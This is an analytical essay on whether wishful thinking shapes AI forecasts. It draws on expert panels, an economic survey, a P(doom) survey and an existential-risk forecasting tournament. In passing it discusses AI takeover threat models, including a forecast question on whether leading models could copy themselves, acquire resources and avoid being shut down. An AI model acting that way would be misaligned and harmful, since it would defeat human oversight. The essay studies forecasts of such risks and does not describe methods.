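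A few experiments isolate the motive. In one by Dawson and colleagues, which Herd describes, people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about 15% normally chose the cards that could refute it, but about 50% did when the rule implied that they might die early. Wanting the rule to be false made people better at testing it. People who dislike a scenario may therefore be good at finding objections to it, even if they are poor judges of how much those objections matter.

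Herd's most original claim is that these biases compound. People choose how to frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it and remember it. Then they listen to others they trust, who have done the same. Herd gives each stage a factor by which it multiplies the odds of the favored conclusion. For a typical thinker, the factors are:

| Stage | Own bias | Bias from trusted people | Basis for the first figure |
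|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Studies of political bias |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Memory experiments |

These multiply to 9, which Herd reduces to 6.6 because the biases won't all push in the same direction. Herd concludes that a claim deserving 50% credence would get almost 87%, or 58% from a very careful thinker. Herd calls the numbers very rough and invites readers to substitute their own.

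More than half of the table is guesswork, since Herd assumes that the people we trust add about as much bias as we do. If we count only the three stages backed by measurements and apply the same reduction for conflicting biases, 50% becomes 66% instead of 87%. That would still be a substantial bias.

Even the measured factors can't be used in the table as multipliers on the odds. Reading 1.9 times as many articles for a view as against it doesn't multiply the odds by 1.9. Suppose someone reads 19 articles in favor and 10 against, and each one shifts the odds by 2%. The nine extra articles multiply the odds by only 1.2. If each article shifts the odds by 10%, the factor is 2.4, and it rises to more than 5,000 if the person reads ten times as many independent articles on each side. So the true factor could be far below or far above Herd's, depending on how much people read and how often the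 articles repeat one another. Readers who know that the selection was lopsided can also allow for that.

A strong bias in selection also limits the effect of a bias in evaluation, because someone who never reads the other side has few opposing arguments to judge harshly. A bias at one stage may reach the final belief in a weaker form. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people chose "psychics" to tell them how they had done in a series of lotteries, and some of these psychics leaned toward good news. People who saw more predicted wins believed they had won more often, but an increase of one standard deviation in the wins they saw went with an increase of only 0.225 in the wins they estimated.

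Herd is probably right that biases at different stages can add up, and that measuring only one stage can understate the total. The claim that they multiply is much less well supported. Herd acknowledges that no study has captured the net effect. A study could measure it by giving people different stakes in the same question, letting them research it freely for several weeks, and comparing their final probabilities.

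No data support the framing stage, but Herd gives a good example from AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six successive steps and estimated the risk at about 5%, later 10%. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well and put the risk above 90%. Herd found that accepting either framework as it stood pushed the estimate strongly toward its author's, and could make the two agree only with deliberate effort. This could happen even if neither man wanted the answer he reached.

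### Forecasts that nobody will check soon

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they expect someone to check a forecast, because they don't want to be wrong or disappointed. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, in *Wishful thinking in response to events*, cite research in which wishful thinking about an election faded as polling day approached. A forecast about 2060 won't be checked for decades. Its outcome is also uncertain, like those of the close football games in which fans' bias was largest. These are reasons to expect more desirability bias in long-range AI forecasts than in the experiments, though the longest experiment described here lasted a few months.

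The direction of the bias is harder to predict. When Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammates in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. Wanting a teammate to win may have made people focus on that teammate and forget that the opponent would find the hard categories difficult too. Someone who badly wants humanity to survive might likewise focus on how hard it is to make AI safe and become too pessimistic. People may also lower their expectations to protect themselves from disappointment.

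AI developers can influence the outcome, which is a further complication. A runner who wants to win a race will train harder, so the wish is a legitimate reason to expect a better result. For that reason, Krizan and Windschitl left out studies in which people controlled the outcome. A company leader who is determined to build a system by 2030 has some reason to expect it by then, but that determination is a poor reason to expect the system to be safe or hospitals to adopt it.

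Surveys of AI forecasters usually can't randomly assign what people want to happen, so they can only record whether people who want an outcome also tend to expect it. In politics, they nearly always do. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking may explain part of this, but some voters may have come to like Roosevelt because he seemed likely to win, and others may have known things about a candidate that made them both like him and expect him to do well. The same explanations may apply to people who both like AI and expect a great deal from it.

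Surveying the same people twice gives slightly better evidence of whether they forecast what they want. Barnfield and colleagues asked 2,019 Germans before and after the 2021 federal election which parties would form the next government. The result ruled out many coalitions, and the expectations of different parties' supporters either moved closer together or shifted in parallel. People still tended to expect the parties they liked to end up in government, but there was no sign that preferences had made anyone reject the news. The remaining gap could have come from wishful thinking years earlier, or from people having heard different things about the parties. A survey that asks AI researchers only once how much they want an outcome and how likely they think it is provides even weaker evidence, because it can't show how either answer changes with the news.

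## Surveys that compare forecasts across communities

Surveys can test a cruder prediction without asking people what they want. If taste drives AI forecasts, those forecasts should differ more between groups with different skills and values than within them. Economists, for example, should cluster around one forecast and AI company staff around another. If the groups' forecasts overlap almost completely, something other than the tastes of their professions must explain most of the disagreement.

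Researchers can check this with a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in a set of forecasts into parts that add up to the whole. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one economist gives equal odds to economic growth of 1% and 3%, and another gives equal odds to 3% and 5%. Each economist's two figures are one point from their average, so individual uncertainty contributes a variance of 1. The economists' averages, 2% and 4%, are each one point from the overall mean of 3%, so disagreement contributes another 1. Half of the total variance of 2 therefore comes from uncertainty and half from disagreement.

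If we add two AI company employees whose figures are half a point higher than the economists', the economists average 3% and the employees 3.5%. Each average is a quarter of a point from the new overall mean, so the difference between the professions adds a variance of only 0.06. Nearly all the disagreement is still within the professions. If each economist had expected 2% and each employee 4%, all the disagreement would have been between the professions.

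### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer a new survey every month for three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

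In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found no systematic differences among the four kinds of expert in the first three rounds. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would have produced about 20. Economists weren't consistently more skeptical than the other groups, and people in the industry weren't consistently more excited.

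The experts disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. An expert's profession was little help in predicting which side of these disagreements they were on.

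Superforecasters were also close to the experts. On 69% of the forecasts about AI progress, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters' preference for base rates could explain that gap, but not why they expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of new drug sales in 2040, when experts expected only 25%.

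The public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons. For instance, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Even between these two groups, the forecasts overlapped a lot. According to Murphy and colleagues, a randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

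Company leaders stood out because they had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected it later. This is the clearest sign in LEAP of a group whose forecasts fit its interests, but the comparison is uneven. The leaders' predictions came from essays, interviews and social media posts, while panelists answered precisely worded questions. The press also has more reason to quote leaders who make bold predictions.

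Twenty of the industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so working in the industry apparently isn't enough to make people forecast like its leaders. Leaders have more money at stake than their staff. They may also know more about unreleased models, and people who expected slow progress would have been less likely to start a company to build AGI. LEAP's data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

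### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses people at most kinds of work, as the closest match to the world at that time. The average expert's answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance that the scenario would be the closest match.

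The two numbers can easily differ. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. The expected vote share is then (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%), or 26%. A panelist with the same view of AI but less trust in the panel would give a different answer.

After another reader spotted the problem, the blogger titotal raised it with the institute, which corrected its wording. The institute now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction doesn't show how people understood the question when they answered, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute had a decent reason for phrasing the question as it did, because it wants to score the forecasts later and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Titotal accepted that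 the error didn't undermine the rest of the report.

The phrasing does matter for comparisons between groups. When everyone predicts the verdict of the same panel, a panelist with an unusual view may shift their answer toward what they expect the others to say. Some of the agreement on this question could therefore come from how it was phrased.

### Timelines in 2026

LEAP still uses panel verdicts for some questions, including one about when AGI will arrive. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.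 If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of 2065 or later. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The three-year gap between the groups is much smaller than the 26-year range that covers the middle half of the median expert's forecast.

Superforecasters also expected a nearer-term milestone sooner than experts did. The research organization METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. In the first LEAP surveys, superforecasters had usually predicted slower progress than experts when the two groups disagreed, so a fixed taste for dull futures doesn't describe them very well.

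Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average among superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

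In the same survey, the groups with shorter timelines were also more optimistic about AI, which does look like desirability bias. Superforecasters had the shortest timelines and were the most likely to think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive (69.8%), followed by experts (57.5%) and the public (42.0%). That bias should also have led the more optimistic groups to play down AI's dangers, but they rated those dangers as more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, against 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

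The public seems to expect less from AI, whether good or bad. Greater familiarity with the technology could explain the difference. So could a taste for living in important times, which would raise forecasts of both good and bad outcomes.

### Forecasts of the US economy

A much longer survey shows disagreement within and between groups in more detail. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average. They forecast the economy as they expected it to develop, and again assuming AI had reached one of three levels by 2030.

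In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or even days. The scenarios describe what AI can do and don't specify how widely people will use it.

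For most of the analysis, Karger and colleagues combined the industry and policy people as "AI experts". The median forecasts were:

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Same period, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
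| Public | 19% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts are almost identical in the near term and differ more in the more distant and dramatic case, where one would expect taste to have more influence. But individual forecasts also differ more there. In the rapid scenario for 2045–2049, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 3.1% to 10%, a much wider spread than the 1.8-point gap between their median and the economists'.

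Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small relative to disagreement within them. They also ran a variance decomposition to find out what people disagree about. It has four parts, because people can be uncertain or disagree about which scenario will happen, and also about what growth will be in a given scenario. For GDP growth, the shares of the variance were:

| Source of variance | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
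|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The economists disagreed far more about how AI would affect the economy than about how capable it would become. If this holds generally, it would be important, because many people arguing about AI assume that they disagree about the technology.

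The method could have given the opposite answer. In an invented example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect about 2% growth otherwise. Differences between the scenarios then account for 89% of the variance. In the real survey, the median economist expected only 3.3% growth in 2025–2029 even if progress was rapid, so it hardly mattered how likely economists thought rapid progress was.

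None of the four parts compares one group with another, so the table doesn't test whether professions have different tastes, but the study's standard deviations allow a rough check. For growth in 2050, the variance for economists and AI experts together is 5.03, and the average of their separate variances is about 4.92. The difference between the groups accounts for the remainder, around 2% of the total, while disagreement between individuals accounts for about 27%. For 2030, the difference between the groups is too small to show up. The differences between the economists and AI experts who took part are far smaller than the taste account predicts.

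The groups differed much more in their politics than in their forecasts. A government job guarantee had the support of 13.7% of the economists, 34.6% of the AI experts and 57.1% of the public. People can evidently want very different policies and still expect much the same growth rate. But supporting a job guarantee isn't the same as wanting a particular AI future, and nobody asked respondents how much they would like the rapid scenario.

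The survey may have made people look more alike than they are. It displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stuck too closely to it. People who all start from 2.4% growth and adjust a little will end up with similar forecasts. Karger and colleagues also capped the pooled growth forecasts at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance, although some experts had gone well above that. A test of taste needs to include views that few people accept, such as a forecast of 30% growth.

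Participation was also low, with about 3% of the experts contacted (147 of 4,866) finishing the survey. People willing to spend eight hours on careful forecasts may be more like one another than like their colleagues.

A comparison with LEAP suggests that forecasts can depend a lot on who is surveyed and when. LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the figure in the longer survey. That gap is bigger than the one between economists and AI experts within either survey. LEAP's economists answered later, when AI had advanced further, and researchers had recruited them differently, so it's hard to say which of these caused the gap.

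### Unfamiliar ideas

Profession predicts little in these surveys, but familiarity with the arguments about AI risk might predict more. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

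Many respondents were barely familiar with the safety ideas. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that machines with different goals might all seek resources), or had heard only the name. People who knew less about it were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

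Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If that is right, narrow acceptance of AI-risk scenarios is weak evidence against them, because many of the experts who reject them haven't examined the case. But worry about AI could also lead people to learn the research. People who are already worried have a reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who think the subject is silly don't. Similarly, people who can explain the houses of the zodiac are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that ignorance causes doubt about it.

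Knowing the vocabulary may also be a sign of belonging to a subculture. One of Field's four terms is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. Only 8% of respondents knew it well or fairly well. The term comes from the rationalist community, so a person who knows it has probably spent time with that community's writings. This makes it almost impossible to separate what respondents know from the subculture they belong to. A skeptic could add that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and attribute their worry to that.

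Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings about advanced technology makes people more concerned. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were such warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect.

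This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance keeps people calm, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a few minutes with an excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a field. The link with familiarity is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

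### Subcultures inside professions

One comparison in Field's survey does fit the taste account. AI safety researchers, the group most like a subculture, differed widely from the two large professions in rating the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers gave it an average of 1.57, while academics gave it 3.27 and people in industry gave it 3.57.

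There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply for such a fellowship, so the gap doesn't prove bias. Grouping respondents by profession can also hide differences in subculture, because an economist who has read LessWrong for fifteen years is counted with one who thinks the site is a cult.

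LEAP's policy group mixes people in a similar way. It includes staff of GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which work on risks from advanced AI. It also includes staff of AI Now, which focuses on the power of today's technology companies, and of general think tanks such as Brookings. The average of their forecasts could look ordinary even if they disagreed about nearly everything. Neither LEAP nor the economic survey sampled AI-risk circles as a separate group. When other researchers compared AI-risk experts with superforecasters, the two groups gave very different forecasts about extinction.

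A small subculture also has little effect on a survey's overall statistics, however unusual its answers are. The safety researchers in Field's survey differed from everyone else by about 1.5 standard deviations. A group like that making up 3% of a panel would account for only about 7% of the variance in the answers and would hardly change the median. So the taste account could be true of a few small communities and still fail to explain the spread of answers in surveys of whole professions.

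Agreement between groups also can't reveal a bias they all share. In late 2025, LEAP asked how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though this was only five problems out of fifteen and might have been partly luck.

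But something similar happened with METR's test in spring 2026. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians of between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so all three groups had probably underestimated progress despite agreeing closely.

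## Tournaments and debates between AI-risk experts and superforecasters

In recent panels, experts and superforecasters have mostly agreed about how fast AI will progress. In 2022 and 2023 they disagreed a great deal about whether AI would destroy humanity, and researchers ran two projects to see whether the two sides could persuade each other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). The forecasters included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

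The tournament had four stages. People first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts once more.

The organizers offered rewards for accuracy and for explanations that other people found persuasive. They could score forecasts about the next few years against what happened, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast.

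As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were 12% and 2.13% for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other dangers. The median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the median superforecaster's 0.074%. For AI, the ratio is about eight. The disagreement about AI is far larger in percentage points but similar in relative terms.

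Nobody knows how to elicit such small probabilities reliably. In the researchers' separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but their exact medians are still not very reliable.

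Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that neither side "materially moved the other's views", although both had an incentive to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. Many were tired by the time the two groups met in mixed teams, and most of the debate took place in comment threads. One participant, Peter McCluskey, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had almost forgotten smart people could think recent AI was mostly hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue the point.

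### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more support, using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of them.

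Over eight weeks, the skeptics read up on the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The groups' final forecasts still didn't overlap, since the highest among skeptics was 2% and the lowest among concerned participants was 2.4%.

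Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like a skeptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

The groups were much further apart than in the tournament because the researchers had picked people with extreme views. That selection also makes it less impressive that the skeptics held to their views. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one of the concerned participants pointed out that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would mean much more than failing to convince some who were selected for disagreeing.

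It is not unusual for opponents to finish an adversarial collaboration unconvinced. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. More time might not have helped the two sides of the AI-risk debate agree. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

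### The search for a crux

The participants' main job was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. They wanted answers by 2030, so that people could learn something long before 2100. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. They tried out 33 of them with ten-minute forecasts, and spent about an hour each on four questions, one of which extended to 2070.

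For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate would have to be if the answer was no:

risk if no = (risk now − chance of yes × risk if yes) / chance of no

The question that most narrowed the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, a group that measures what AI can do, or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

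Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for every pair of opponents and reported the middle result. It belongs to a skeptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Risk now | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake would barely change. A no would narrow it to 19.2 points. Their average probability of a yes is 22%, so the gap they should expect is (0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2), or about 21.6 points. The best crux found would therefore close the gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, slightly more than simple subtraction gives, because they measure disagreement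 on a logarithmic scale.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic, disappointing as it may sound after two months of work. People can't expect learning the answer to a question to raise or lower their own estimates on average. So if two people give the same chance of a yes, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, however much it matters to them. A short-run question can be expected to narrow a long-run disagreement only if the two sides give different chances of a yes.

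Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree about extinction because Alice gives explosive growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree almost completely once 2030 comes. The real participants had no question that would settle their disagreement this way. In the tournament, too, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

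The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their views. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1% later. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave this only a 1% chance of happening. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned group, which would lower its estimates slightly if 2030 arrived without such a finding.

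The 5% figure is for one question at a time. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises together, which could change their views much more.

The questions that mattered most to each side were about whether its own people would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign of important new evidence, rather than tribal loyalty. That is sensible, but it means that each side relies on people whose judgment the other side ignores.

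### What the participants thought they disagreed about

The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics thought AI would take much longer to surpass people at everything that matters, including physical work, and saw no strong reason to expect it to develop goals that required getting rid of us. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard and that society would react to early signs of danger. The concerned participants thought that AI would soon go from powerful to overwhelming, that many different goals would give it reasons to take our resources, and that competition would make its developers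 careless.

The underlying disagreement was about which outcome needs explaining. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while their opponents said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Yael summed up these positions as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", where "conjunctive" means that several things must all happen. Herd had run into the same problem with Carlsmith's and Soares's opposite ways of breaking down the risk.

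Most participants could summarize their opponents' arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain much. But another reader of the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first item on that group's own list, the claim that survival needs many things to go right. If the skeptics never quite took in that their opponents saw disaster as the default, they missed a large part of the disagreement.

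The sides also chose different precedents. Humanity has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries without dying out, which suggests a chance of extinction of about 1 in 3,000 per century, or 0.03%. The concerned participants preferred the precedent of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, which suggests a far higher risk. Both are base rates, and there is no formula for deciding which one applies to AI.

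A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. The median forecasts were:

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

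(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Over a thousand years, the skeptics are almost as worried as the concerned participants. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. So much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous is about when it will be. Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the skeptics' wider list includes disasters that most people would survive.

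### Why the gap might have lasted

The economist Matt Clancy argued in 2023 that the groups' histories could produce such a gap. People who make a career of studying a danger, like those who join AI-risk communities, tend to be worried about it already. Superforecasters have their forecasts scored for years, and anyone who keeps predicting disasters that don't happen scores poorly.

The tournament's nuclear forecasts fit this account, since the experts there were also about seven times as worried as the superforecasters, and science fiction doesn't explain that gap. The recruiting fits too, since about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who finished may have been unusual even among experts.

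The part about feedback is weaker. Several of the concerned participants had good forecasting records, and Sempere, who belongs to a successful forecasting group, puts the chance of doom at about 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. If getting scored made people less pessimistic, the most accurate forecasters should have been the least worried. Feedback also can't correct someone who underestimates the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

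Researchers could test for selection by following people from before they choose a career. If future risk experts are already more worried than their classmates, and years of study don't widen the difference, selection explains the gap. Analysts whose employers assigned them to AI risk would provide an even better test. If they became as worried as people who chose the field, selection couldn't be the main cause. To test the effect of feedback, researchers could score a random half of the risk experts on a few hundred short-run questions and see whether that half became less worried about 2100.

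The superforecasters' habit of trusting base rates could also explain the gap. It made them successful because most tournament questions are about whether something will change within a year or two, and usually it doesn't. But the habit can't fully explain the gap, because people who just assumed the future would resemble the past wouldn't give a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all mental work.

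If the habit is the cause, it should also affect forecasts on subjects unrelated to AI. Researchers could collect cases from medicine or engineering in which a well-supported theory predicted a sharp break with the past, and ask superforecasters about them without revealing the outcomes. If the superforecasters were too slow to expect change there as well, the habit would be a good explanation. If they forecast these cases well, we would have to look for a reason specific to AI.

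The median skeptic spent 80 hours learning and changed their forecast by 0.02 percentage points. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that experts know more, because superforecasters who learn what the experts know should then move toward them. Two of the skeptics were already domain experts, so people can evidently know the field without being worried. But 80 hours is only about two weeks of full-time work, and an expert's judgment may rest on experience that can't be gained from reading. The tournament also used "expert" loosely, counting generalists from think tanks as well as published AI researchers, and McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

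A proper test would be to pay randomly chosen superforecasters, including some who are undecided, to work in the field for a year. Knowledge would best explain the experts' forecasts if the superforecasters came to share them and if AI experts who had never mixed with AI-risk circles gave similar ones. If the superforecasters changed their forecasts only after making friends in those circles, social pressure would be a serious alternative explanation.

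The last explanation is that the groups began with different assumptions and the evidence so far is too weak to override them. Suppose both sides saw evidence that was ten times as likely if AI will destroy us as if it won't. Someone who had put the chance of destruction at 0.1% would raise it to 1%, and someone who had put it at 25% would raise it to 77%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before.

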